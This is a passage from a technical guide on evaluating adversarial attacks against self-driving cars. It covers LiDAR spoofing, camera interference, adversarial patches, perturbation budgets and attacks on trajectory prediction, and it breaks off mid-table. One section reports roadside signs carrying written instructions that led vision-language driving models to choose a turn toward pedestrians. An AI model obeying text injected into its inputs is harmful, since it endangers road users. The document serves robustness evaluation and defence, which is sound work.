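| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
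| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The Horizon result is strong. Without an attack, its detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres. Under attack, it almost never found him beyond 20 metres, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h assuming zero reaction time. The AT128 result is strong only at longer range. If success means a missed pedestrian, the attack achieved nothing between 20 and 30 metres, because the detector already missed him about half the time without an attack. Readers could not tell this from the success rate without the matching no-attack rate.

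The same team also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai. At 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable car that it had stopped for without the attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle used an older LiDAR and grouped nearby points into objects without a neural network. The team's faster runs measured only detection, so the attack's effect on driving was tested only at low speed. The researchers think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but their test site did not allow them to try one. Their setup assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and they note that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures.

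A spoofed point cloud can also mislead the localisation module. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in three LiDAR-based localisation algorithms on real ground vehicles. Testers whose threat model includes a roadside laser should therefore not assume that it affects only the detector.

If a vehicle combines several sensors, the evaluator also has to state whether the attacker can reach more than one at the same time. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes an attack that spoofs the camera and the LiDAR together, so that they agree on the same false object. Assuming the attacker can reach only one of them makes the combined system look safer, and a reader can't judge the result without knowing which assumption the evaluator made.

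### Interference and covers on cameras

Electromagnetic interference reaches a camera's circuits without changing the light that enters the lens. It can corrupt rows of pixels as they leave the camera, which leaves coloured stripes across the picture. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a physical attack and cites earlier work that did it with a device as small as a credit card, placed close to the camera.

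They simulated the stripes on 10,000 recorded traffic images and ran three models that detect objects and mark the drivable road. They scored object detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. In clear weather, one model, A-YOLOM, scored 0.80 without an attack, 0.70 under mild interference (1 to 6 stripes), 0.47 under moderate (7 to 12) and 0.29 under severe (13 to 20). Its score for finding the drivable road fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.79.

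Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against 300 real attacked images, which another team had made by photographing 100 ordinary pictures at three strengths of interference. A range of detectors lost about as much accuracy on the simulated stripes as on the real ones, and a statistical test found no significant difference. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, and none of the 300 pictures was taken from a moving car. The traffic results also measure general damage and don't show that an attacker could make one chosen car disappear.

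*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference with the circuits in a LiDAR's receivers, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. An evaluator who considers only lasers when listing LiDAR attacks will miss this kind of interference.

An attacker who can touch a parked vehicle can put a film over the camera lens, which requires no electronics. Li, Schmidt and Kolter showed in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) that a mostly transparent sticker made an image classifier give a chosen wrong label about half the time. The sticker appears in the same place in every frame however the car moves, so the attacker doesn't have to account for distance when designing it. But the attacker can't adapt it to the scene, and has to reach the vehicle without being stopped. Opaque tape over the lens is the easy alternative to compare it with.

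### From a printed pattern to pixels

Placing an object in the scene requires the least from the attacker once the object is in position. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), for example, describes a sheet of infrared-absorbing material that an attacker hangs beside the road to remove parts of the LiDAR's view and disturb localisation. The attacker never touches the vehicle, and the sheet still worked when it was misaligned by up to 30 degrees.

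A printed pattern meant to fool a camera has to work despite more distortion than a digital attack faces. A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen shows, and sunlight, shade and headlights change the colours again. The camera then sets its own exposure and colour balance, adds noise, and often compresses the image. A digital attack avoids these changes because it alters the image data after they have happened.

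Distance and motion limit which changes to the road scene a camera can resolve. A camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels sees an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ as about $fw/d$ pixels wide. With $f = 1000$, a detail 2 centimetres wide on a roadside sign covers 2 pixels at 10 metres but only half a pixel at 40 metres, where the camera blends it with its surroundings.

Getting closer brings motion blur. If the sign stands a distance $s$ to the side of the camera's path and the car drives at speed $v$, the sign's image moves sideways by about

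$$\frac{f\,s\,v\,\tau}{d^2}$$

pixels during an exposure of $\tau$ seconds. For a sign 3 metres to the side, a car at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) and a long exposure of 10 milliseconds, that is 4.5 pixels at 10 metres and 0.3 pixels at 40 metres. The 2-centimetre detail is too small from far away and too smeared from nearby. An attacker therefore needs large, coarse shapes, or a sign that the car approaches head-on.

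### The 2017 dispute and the average over conditions

Earlier work had shown that an adversarial image could still fool a network after someone printed and photographed it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested printed adversarial images from many distances and angles, as a moving car would see them, and the networks read most of the pictures correctly. They suggested that a car would misread an adversarial stop sign only from a small range of distances, but they left open whether anyone could make an example that worked from most viewpoints.

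Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, first published the same year. They 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, changes the attacker's problem. He no longer looks for the pattern that does the most damage in one image, but for the one that does the most damage on average over the conditions he expects:

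$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $x + \delta$ is the object with the pattern on it, $t$ is one set of conditions (such as 25 metres away, slightly from the left, in shade), and $t(x+\delta)$ is the picture the camera would take. $\mathcal{T}$ describes how often each set of conditions occurs. The search can run like PGD, except that in each round the program draws a few dozen sets of conditions from $\mathcal{T}$, renders the current pattern under each, and follows the average gradient.

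The turtle showed that one physical object can fool a classifier from many viewpoints, which Lu and colleagues had left unresolved. It did not answer the question in their title, because the test used a classifier on photographs rather than a detector in a moving car, and nobody had shown that a vehicle would act on the error. For many attacks, that is still unknown.

Lu and colleagues were also right that an attack computed for a single view works less well from other views. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues measured this in *CHAI* (2025), using a simulated task where a drone must choose a rooftop to land on and an attacker puts up a sign to mislead it. Signs tuned to single views worked on 84% of those views and 48% of new ones. A sign tuned to several views worked on 73% of those views and 71% of new ones.

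Results broken down by distance help show whether a car can detect an object in time to react, which an average can hide. Suppose a car approaches a poster from 40 metres to 10 metres. One poster hides its target in every frame between 40 and 30 metres and in none after that. Another hides it in a third of the frames throughout the approach. Both average 33% over the distance, but with the first poster the car still has 30 metres to react when the target becomes visible.

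The evaluator also has to justify the conditions covered by $\mathcal{T}$. If they include every season, angle and type of weather, the search produces a compromise pattern that is weak in all of them, and the test underestimates an attacker who can choose one straight street at noon. But a pattern optimized for a single recorded approach may fail on the next car.

### Printed words that a driving model reads

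Vision-language driving models can read text in the scene, so an attacker can try to give them instructions on a sign. Burbano and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, a driving agent that queries a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. In one scene, the car is stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. After the researchers added a sign, the model chose to turn left towards the pedestrians, and its output justified the turn as following the traffic signal.

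The attacker can query the model and knows the standing instructions its developers gave it, but not its parameters. A second language model proposes short phrases for a sign, and a search then picks the phrase and colours that work best across a set of images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, running inside DriveLM, chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of trials on the images used for the search. On new images, it did so in 81.9% of trials with the sign and 2.1% without it. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action in 51% of trials on new images with the sign and 33% without it. The sign added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL.

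The wording accounted for more of the effect than the design. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, phrases found by the search succeeded in 66% of trials with GPT-4o in plain colours such as black and white, and optimising the colours raised this to 84%. An attacker with a marker pen and a list of good phrases could therefore achieve most of that success rate.

These DriveLM figures come from a digital test of a physical attack. The researchers pasted the signs into recorded nuScenes images, so printing, glare and motion blur did not affect the signs' text. They counted an attack as successful when the model named the action the attacker wanted, but no car carried out that action. Both models were general-purpose products not trained specifically for driving, and a model with that training might respond differently to a roadside instruction.

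They did print signs for a small robotic vehicle that faced another robot as an obstacle, and tested the models on photographs from its camera under different lighting and positions. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of trials with the sign on the obstacle, 93% with the sign beside it and 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54%, 42% and 17% of trials, respectively. This shows that printed words can still influence the models when a real camera photographs them at close range. The test doesn't measure the effect on a car at 50 km/h, whose camera would have to make out the letters from far enough away for them to affect its driving.

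Removing all text from the images would block the attack, but the car would also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. Tests of a model that reads text should therefore include harmless and legitimate signs, to check whether the model can tell them from an attacker's.

### When a result from one access point carries over to another

The most common mistake with access points is to test with pixel-level changes and then draw conclusions about what people at the roadside could do. Whether the detector passes or fails such a test, we still don't know if a poster on a car would fool it. Suppose the detector still finds the grey hatchback when PGD may change every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. A black poster on a light boot could change some pixels by 200 steps, which is far more than the test allowed. If the detector fails, it failed against an attack that altered the sky and the road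 as well as the car and computed a new pattern for every frame, which no poster can do.

A digital test can support a claim about posters under one condition: its allowed changes must include everything a poster could do to the image. Let $r_k(\delta)$ be the change that a poster $\delta$ makes to frame $k$ of an approach with $K$ frames, and $S_k$ the digital changes that the test allows in that frame. If $S_k$ contains $r_k(\delta)$ for every possible poster, then

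$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k\big(r_k(\delta)\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{\delta_k \in S_k} L_k(\delta_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the loss in frame $k$. The right-hand side belongs to an attacker who can repaint the poster's area from scratch in every frame. A detector that withstands him also withstands any fixed poster in that area, as far as the loss measures the harm and the search was strong enough to find the maximum. Few detectors are likely to pass so severe a test, and a failure leaves the question about real posters open.

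The opposite mistake is to declare a detector robust because a few printed patterns failed in the rain. Their failure doesn't show that the detector would withstand a program that writes directly to the image stream, since such a program can make changes that a poster can't. A better poster might still work too, because the designer may have averaged over the wrong conditions.

Most teams can't afford to print thousands of patterns and drive past them, so they will keep simulating physical attacks. The comparison by Liao and colleagues suggests that simulating many cases and checking a sample against the real attack is a reasonable compromise. For a poster, the sample should include prints filmed through the vehicle's own camera at the speeds and distances the claim covers, because another camera may expose, sharpen and compress the same poster differently.

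## Setting the budget for camera and LiDAR attacks

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change at the access point the evaluator has chosen. The limit can be a number of brightness steps, the area of a sticker or a number of laser points. The unit matters as much as the number, because a limit in the wrong unit can exclude easy attacks and allow impossible ones.

### What an Lp budget measures

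Most budgets for camera images use an Lp norm, which reduces the whole change to one number. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ be the changes to the individual colour values in a frame. The two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L2 norm grows with both the size and the number of changes, while the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. An L-infinity limit of 8 brightness steps, usually written 8/255, lets each colour value change by up to about 3% of its range.

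These budgets became standard largely because they are convenient. One number defines exactly which changes are allowed, a program can enforce the limit by clipping, and two laboratories that use the same number test against the same attacker. A small budget is also a rough proxy for invisibility, so evaluators don't have to test whether people notice the changes. Mądry and colleagues allowed 8 steps in their tests on small colour photographs, and many later tests on colour images kept that number.

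An Lp budget suits an attacker with digital access, who can alter every pixel. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) tests such a budget on three networks that compute steering and acceleration directly from camera images. The attacker has full knowledge of the network and adds one fixed pattern to every frame of a recorded drive to make the network steer right and speed up. The changes were limited to 2 steps on simulated video and 5 on real video so that the altered frames still looked like the originals.

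On simulated video, the pattern shifted the steering output by an average of 29.2 degrees in one network and 25.6 in another. On real video, it shifted the third network's output by only 3.5 degrees, despite the larger budget. This smaller shift doesn't prove the third network is more robust, because the network, the footage and the budget all differed. The third network also uses optical flow, which describes how pixels move between frames, and the attack didn't alter that input.

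Holding the budget fixed allows a fair comparison between attacks. With the same limit of 2 steps, the single-step fast gradient sign method shifted the first network's steering by 1.0 degree, while *UniAda* shifted it by 29.2 degrees. An evaluator who had used only the weaker attack would have passed a network that fails badly within the same budget. The stronger result still covers only an attacker who has the recording in advance, because the researchers computed each pattern on the same 15 to 66 frames on which they measured the errors. The test also did not involve a car acting on the network's outputs.

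For changes to the road scene, Lp norms group together attacks that have little in common. In a frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels with three colour values per pixel, moving every value by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of about 16,600. A black sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and moves each value there by 200 steps gives about 17,300. The L2 norms are nearly equal, but the sticker's L-infinity norm is 25 times larger. Neither norm indicates whether a person at the roadside could make the change.

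A budget of 8/255 fits shadows even less well. A tree's shadow can easily darken a road pixel from 160 to 80, which is ten times the change the budget allows, although no driver would find the shadow unusual.

### Budgets in physical units

For a physical attack, the evaluator should state the budget in units that someone could measure at the roadside and give the reason for each limit.

| What the attacker changes | Unit for the budget | What sets the limit |
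|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Area in square centimetres, and place on the object | The object's free surface and the time available to fasten the patch |
| Colours of the print | The colours that the camera records from test prints | Ink, material and the light on the object |
| Projected light | Lux added to the surface | The projector's output and distance, and the light already there |
| Shadow | Outline, and share of the light removed | The sun's position and the object that casts the shadow |
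| Added object | Dimensions, material and mounting place | What a person can carry or a vehicle can bear |
| False LiDAR points | Number per scan, angular width and placement error | The spoofing laser and the timing of the target LiDAR |
| Missing LiDAR points | Width of the sector in degrees, and share of points removed | The same equipment, which may remove fewer points from a wider sector |

A budget for projected light is hard to interpret without the ambient light level. A 3,000-lumen projector that lights one square metre adds 3,000 lux. Full sunlight provides about 100,000 lux, so at noon the projector adds about 3%. Under street lamps that provide 10 lux, it adds 300 times as much light as the lamps do. An evaluator who tests only at night therefore has to limit the claim to night-time conditions.

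The budget for an added object needs to specify its material and placement as well as its maximum size. A LiDAR may respond differently to a cardboard box and a metal one of the same shape, and a box on a car's roof changes the point cloud differently from one on the road. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to clarify how such tests should state the problem and run the experiment in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*.

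The attacker can also exploit missing points. A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty area behind it in the point cloud, which detectors implicitly use. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues imitate these shadows with materials that a LiDAR measures poorly, and search for the most damaging position and size. The budget for this attack is an area of road surface, and a limit on added points would not constrain it.

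### How large a sticker is in pixels

Physical budgets still have to be converted to pixels before the search can run. The formula is the one already used for details on a roadside sign: a real width $w$ at distance $d$ spans $fw/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The focal length has to match the image that the detector receives, so if the software first halves the frame's width and height, $f$ halves too. The table uses $f = 1000$ and a square sign 0.75 metres wide.

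| | At 40 m | At 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign in the image | 19 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Width of a 0.2 m sticker in the image | 5 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Real width of a patch that spans 13 pixels | 0.52 m | 0.2 m |

The same sticker covers about seven times as many pixels at 15 metres as at 40. If an evaluator fixes the patch at 13 by 13 pixels, it covers 7% of the sign at 15 metres and 48% at 40 metres. A fixed pixel budget therefore allows the attacker a larger physical sticker as distance grows, so the test will exaggerate the danger at long range, understate it at short range, or both.

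A common remedy is to scale the patch with the object. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) centres the patch on the object and makes its size proportional to the rectangle that the object's three-dimensional box forms in the image. This corrects for distance but not for the angle of view. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long fills a rectangle two and a half times as wide from the side as from behind, so the patch's physical size would grow as the car turned side-on. A lorry would also get a larger patch than a hatchback. Fixing the patch's real width and height avoids both problems.

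A bird's-eye-view detector combines images from cameras around the vehicle into one map of the scene from above. If two cameras see the same car, the test must show both of them the same poster at the same place on its bodywork. Optimising a separate patch for each camera would test an attacker whose poster changes depending on which camera sees it. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) argues that patches designed for single images are not enough, because the detector also combines images over time, and proposes patches aligned in three-dimensional space.

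### The patch size in a certificate

A certified defence against patches comes with a proof that no patch within a stated perturbation budget can change the model's answer. The budget is usually one square patch, placed anywhere in the image, that covers about 1% to 3% of the pixels.

One common patch defence masks part of the image and reruns the model, repeating this for many mask positions. The masks are large enough that, wherever an allowed patch is, at least one mask covers it completely and stops it from influencing the model. If the model gives the right answer under every pair of masks, the defence will provably give the right answer whatever the patch contains.

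Researchers developed these budgets mostly for photographs in which one object fills the frame, and they transfer badly to road scenes. A square patch covering 2% of a 1,600 by 900 pixel frame is about 170 pixels wide. The sign in the example is only 50 pixels wide at 15 metres, so the patch could cover it completely, and no defence can guarantee detection of a fully covered sign. A certificate for a sign that small has to be based on a smaller patch.

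A smaller patch brings its own limit. If the proof allows a patch $p$ pixels wide, it covers a sticker of real width $w$ only from a distance of

$$d \ge \frac{f\,w}{p}$$

A certificate for 13 pixels covers the 0.2-metre sticker at distances of about 15 metres or more. At 10 metres, the sticker is 20 pixels wide and the certificate no longer applies. Whether that matters depends on whether the vehicle can still stop within that distance. A certificate for one patch also gives no guarantee against two stickers on the same sign.

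### Road signs and patches measured in inches

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark with patch sizes in inches. It contains 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, a program works out the viewing angle and lighting, then draws the patch to match. The researchers checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch.

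The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches. The medium patch is twice as large, and the large budget allows two medium patches. The attacker knows the detector completely but may use only one design for each type of sign, and computes it from five images. The table shows the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. Two of the detectors had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

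| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | YOLOF, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 |
| 10 × 10 in | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| 10 × 20 in | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less effective than earlier work suggested, since the small patch adds only 11 to 18 percentage points to the undefended detectors' failure rates. The largest budget adds 46 to 54 points, but they give that result less weight because people are likely to notice such large patches. That argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about who would notice and how soon, and it can't justify leaving large patches out of the budget.

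The benchmark also shows how much the light level affects the result. The program reads the dark and bright ends of each sign's pixel values and scales the patch to fit between them. If a shaded sign's values range from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, black ink appears as 0.1 and white paper as 0.4, so the attacker has less than a third of the range available in a digital attack. Without this adjustment, the attack's success rate was 23 percentage points higher against YOLOF and 14 points higher against Faster R-CNN.

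Tests on artificial pictures of signs made the attack look even stronger. On a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign, the small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 39% of the signs the detector had found without a patch. It fooled the detector on 73% when the test used one standard drawing per sign type, pasted into the same kind of street scene. The sign types also ranked differently, so an evaluator couldn't correct the artificial result by subtracting a constant.

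Setting the patch size in inches still requires assumptions about the size of the sign. A US stop sign can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, and the photographs don't show which, so the researchers assumed one standard size for each sign type. A 10-inch patch covers about 21% of the smallest stop sign and 5% of the largest. Using a single patch design per sign type also limits the attacker. In the simpler version, designing a new patch for each sign raised the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5% to 16%.

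### Moving, adding and removing LiDAR points

An attacker with digital access to a point cloud can move, add or remove points, and each type of change needs its own budget. The budget for moving points is usually a maximum distance per point. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) shows examples with a 10-centimetre limit. Many LiDARs measure distance to within a few centimetres, so a 2-centimetre shift could pass for sensor noise, but a 10-centimetre shift is less likely to.

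Researchers often limit point-removal attacks to a share of the whole scan, which has the same flaw as a fixed pixel area. Suppose a LiDAR has 64 beams spaced 0.4 degrees apart and takes a reading every 0.2 degrees around the circle. One scan has up to 115,200 points. The back of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, returns about 1,100 of them at 10 metres but only about 70 at 40 metres. A budget of 0.5% is 576 points, enough to remove about half the points on the near car or all the points on eight distant ones. An evaluator who wants to know how easily an attack can make one car disappear should count the points removed from that car.

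A limit per point has a similar effect in the other direction, because a near car gives the attacker more points to move. This may help explain a result in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026). As the researchers expected, detectors resisted most attacks better on objects within 20 metres, where points are dense, but attacks that shifted points worked about equally well at every distance.

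One study tested four detectors against five attacks on two large driving datasets. Two of the detectors divide the scene into small boxes called voxels, and two divide it into vertical columns called pillars. The study concluded that voxel detectors are more vulnerable to shifted points and pillar detectors to added ones. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, with pillar detectors more vulnerable to shifted points and voxel detectors to added ones. The table shows how much of its normal detection score each detector lost.

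| Detector and test | Points moved | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (pillars), Chandorkar and colleagues | 10% | 85% |
| CenterPoint (voxels), Chandorkar and colleagues | 66% | 4% |
| PointPillars (pillars), Gkillas and colleagues | 67–89% | 12–24% |
| SECOND (voxels), Gkillas and colleagues | 9–35% | 28–35% |

Gkillas and colleagues state their budgets next to the results. They moved points by up to 5, 7 or 10 centimetres, or added 300 points and let the search displace them by up to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 metres. Chandorkar and colleagues put theirs in an appendix, so their main table doesn't show how far any point moved. The two teams also used different attacks, datasets and voxel detectors, and the first two rows count only cars. The results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they undermine any general rule about voxels and pillars.

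An attack's name is a poor guide to its strength. Two teams used LiDAttack, a black-box method that improves a set of candidate changes by trial and error. Chandorkar and colleagues report that it typically lowered their detectors' scores by less than 2.6%, and conclude that the models are robust to black-box attacks. Gkillas and colleagues let their version add 20 points within half a metre of the target's box and make up to 1,000 queries, and it lowered the SECOND detector's score by 25%. Chandorkar and colleagues' broad conclusion about black-box attacks therefore rests on their own configuration of a single attack.

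In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) took their budgets from published LiDAR spoofing equipment instead. They simulated two attacks on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. In the first, the attacker adds 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points in the shape of a car. The lowest range matches what early spoofing devices could inject, and later equipment has injected up to 4,200 points. In the second, the attacker removes most of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle.

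Widening the angle of a removal attack does not always make it stronger. The measured equipment removes all the points in a 20-degree sector, about 7 metres wide at 20 metres, but only 90% of those in a 60-degree sector. CenterPoint lost every target at 20 degrees and 77% of them at 60 degrees, so an attacker would choose the narrower beam. Both loss rates count only the frames in which the simulated laser fired, so the rate over a whole approach would be lower.

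Across nine detectors, those that scored better on ordinary data tended to resist removal attacks better and injection attacks worse. PTT, which had the best ordinary score, missed 50% of the targets in the 60-degree test, while CenterPoint missed 77%. When the attacker injected a car of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed spot on the road, PTT reported it in 50% of cases and CenterPoint in 32%. The researchers suspect a common training technique, pasting recorded objects into other scenes, because it resembles the injection attack, but their evidence is indirect.

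The injection budget also has a weakness, because the number of points comes from real equipment but the simulation arranges them in the shape of a recorded car. Sato and colleagues could inject points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, a sensor from 2016, so a budget for newer sensors should limit where points can be placed as well as how many there are.

### A curve instead of a single value

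*Hi-ALPS* (2025), an experimental study of six LiDAR detectors, argues that adversarial examples cannot in general quantify a detector's robustness. A single attack success rate certainly can't, because it also depends on the attack's budget and search method. Evaluators should therefore plot the failure rate against the budget, starting at zero to show the ordinary error rate and continuing beyond the largest change that the attacker in the threat model could plausibly make.

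The main reason to report a curve instead of a result at one budget is that the ranking of two models can change with the budget. In the road sign benchmark, Faster R-CNN has a mean average precision of 72.9 out of 100 without a patch, ahead of DINO at 68.2. With the small patch, DINO is slightly ahead, at 60.4 to 59.4. With the two large patches, DINO scores 39.5 and Faster R-CNN scores 18.2.

The swap disappears when the detectors are compared by the share of signs they miss or misclassify. Faster R-CNN does better than DINO on this measure at all four patch sizes. This share depends on one confidence threshold for each detector, whereas mean average precision combines results over many thresholds. An evaluator who knows which threshold the vehicle uses should draw the curve at that threshold.

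The *ATLAS* results contain another swap, between CenterPoint and PHiM, a detector that processes the scan in sections as it arrives. The table shows how often each detector reported the false car when that car stayed at a constant distance from the vehicle.

| False points | CenterPoint | PHiM |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 11% | 7% |
| 300–500 | 12% | 14% |
| 500–1,000 | 10% | 23% |

When the false car stood still on the road instead, PHiM did better at the two lower budgets, and the detectors were almost equal at the highest (32% for CenterPoint and 33% for PHiM). Which detector does better therefore also depends on how the false object moves.

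A curve can also expose a weak search. Let $S_b$ be the changes allowed at budget $b$, and $V(b)$ the worst loss that any of them can cause. If a larger budget $b'$ still allows every change that the smaller one did, then

$$S_b \subseteq S_{b'} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(b) \le V(b')$$

A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. Yet in the test by Gkillas and colleagues, added points cut SECOND's score to 65% of normal when they could move up to 0.5 metres, but only to 71% when the limit was 0.7 metres. The search at 0.7 metres therefore missed the stronger attack found at 0.5 metres. The researchers suggest that the larger limit let the points drift away from the places where they do the most damage. The evaluator should start the search at each budget from the best attack found at smaller budgets, and keep that attack if the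 search finds nothing stronger.

The same check applies to the adversarially trained version of DINO in the road sign benchmark. The model failed on 9.4% of signs without a patch and on 1.8% with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches used in training. An attacker who can put up a patch can also choose not to, so the failure curve should not drop below 9.4%. This rule doesn't apply to the laser sectors, because widening the beam reduces the share of points removed, and an attacker at the wider setting can't fall back on the narrower attack.

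The evaluator seldom knows the attacker's limit exactly, and the curve shows how much that uncertainty matters. For example, the evaluator may not know whether a passer-by would tape two sheets of A4 paper to a sign or four, which is roughly the difference between the medium and large patch budgets. Moving from the medium budget to the large one raises the failure rate from 6% to 14% for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and from 27% to 58% for the adversarially trained YOLOF, so a verdict on YOLOF depends heavily on which budget the evaluator assumes.

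## Setting the budget for attacks on trajectory prediction

An attacker can mislead a trajectory predictor just by driving a certain way. Suppose the grey hatchback is now alongside a self-driving car, in the next lane. Its driver shifts from side to side within the lane by a few tens of centimetres, following a pattern that a program computed beforehand. The predictor wrongly forecasts a lane change, and the self-driving car brakes.

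The budget for this attack must limit both how far the hatchback may stray from the path it would otherwise have taken and what it may do with its speed and steering. The speed and steering limits are needed because a list of positions can easily describe motion that no car could perform. A trajectory that a real vehicle could drive is called dynamically feasible. These limits are harder to set than the limit on distance, and mistakes in them have changed published results several times.

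### Measuring a wrong forecast

Let $p_t$ be the predicted position at step $t$, $s_t$ the position the car really reaches, and $T$ the number of steps in the forecast. The two usual error measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE):

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t - s_t\| \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \|p_T - s_T\|$$

A forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 3 metres.

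Neither measure depends on the direction of the error. If the hatchback is to the right of the self-driving car, a forecast that puts it 2 metres too far left may cause braking, while one that puts it 2 metres too far right probably won't. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure directional deviation, the average error towards one chosen side:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$$

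Here $r_t$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's true motion. The paper treats a deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane, as likely to change the self-driving vehicle's plans, because the car's last predicted position is then probably in another lane.

Other attacks cause errors in predicting collisions. In a false-positive collision attack, the predictor forecasts a crash that won't happen, and the vehicle brakes or swerves unnecessarily. In a false-negative collision attack, the attacker's car is heading for the vehicle, but the predictor forecasts a safe path. The false-negative attack is more dangerous because the vehicle may have no time to react once the forecast changes.

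### One metre and three standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study, which they describe as the first of its kind, uses the hatchback scenario. The attacker chooses an upcoming period of a few seconds, forecasts how other traffic will move, computes an altered path for his own car and drives it, perhaps with software controlling the car. His forecasts don't have to be very good. In 75 test scenes, an attacker who had to forecast the other traffic's movements caused 95% as much error as one who knew them in advance.

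They derived the first limit from the width of the road. In their data a lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has

$$\frac{3.7 - 1.7}{2} = 1 \text{ metre}$$

on each side. No position may move by more than that, which keeps the car in its lane and preserves the manoeuvre it was making.

For the second limit, they used the recorded driving to compute the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. An altered path must stay within three standard deviations of the mean on all of these. If it doesn't, the program shrinks the whole alteration until it does.

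The limits this rule produces depend on the dataset as well as on how cars move. The rule allowed a forward acceleration of 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, a set of urban recordings, but only 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM, which covers highways. A top sports car can accelerate at around 10 m/s². Even allowing for differences between city and highway traffic, a gap that large suggests that errors in the recorded positions have inflated some of the limits.

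The rule also leaves out the car's steering limits. A car at speed $v$ on a curve of radius $R$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, so at low speed even a tight limit on sideways acceleration permits very sharp turns. At 1 metre per second, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² allows a turning radius of about 1.1 metres, while an ordinary car needs about 5 metres.

### What the 2022 attack achieved

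The researchers tested three predictors on the three datasets, with 100 scenes from each. FQA and GRIP++ rely mainly on positions, while Trajectron++ also uses estimates of each vehicle's motion and, in one version, a map. The white-box attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62% of attacks, the forecast shifted more than 1.85 metres in the chosen direction.

Two more tests on Apolloscape show how much these figures depend on the budget and on how long the attack must last.

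| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m, one forecast | 239% | 206% | 54% |
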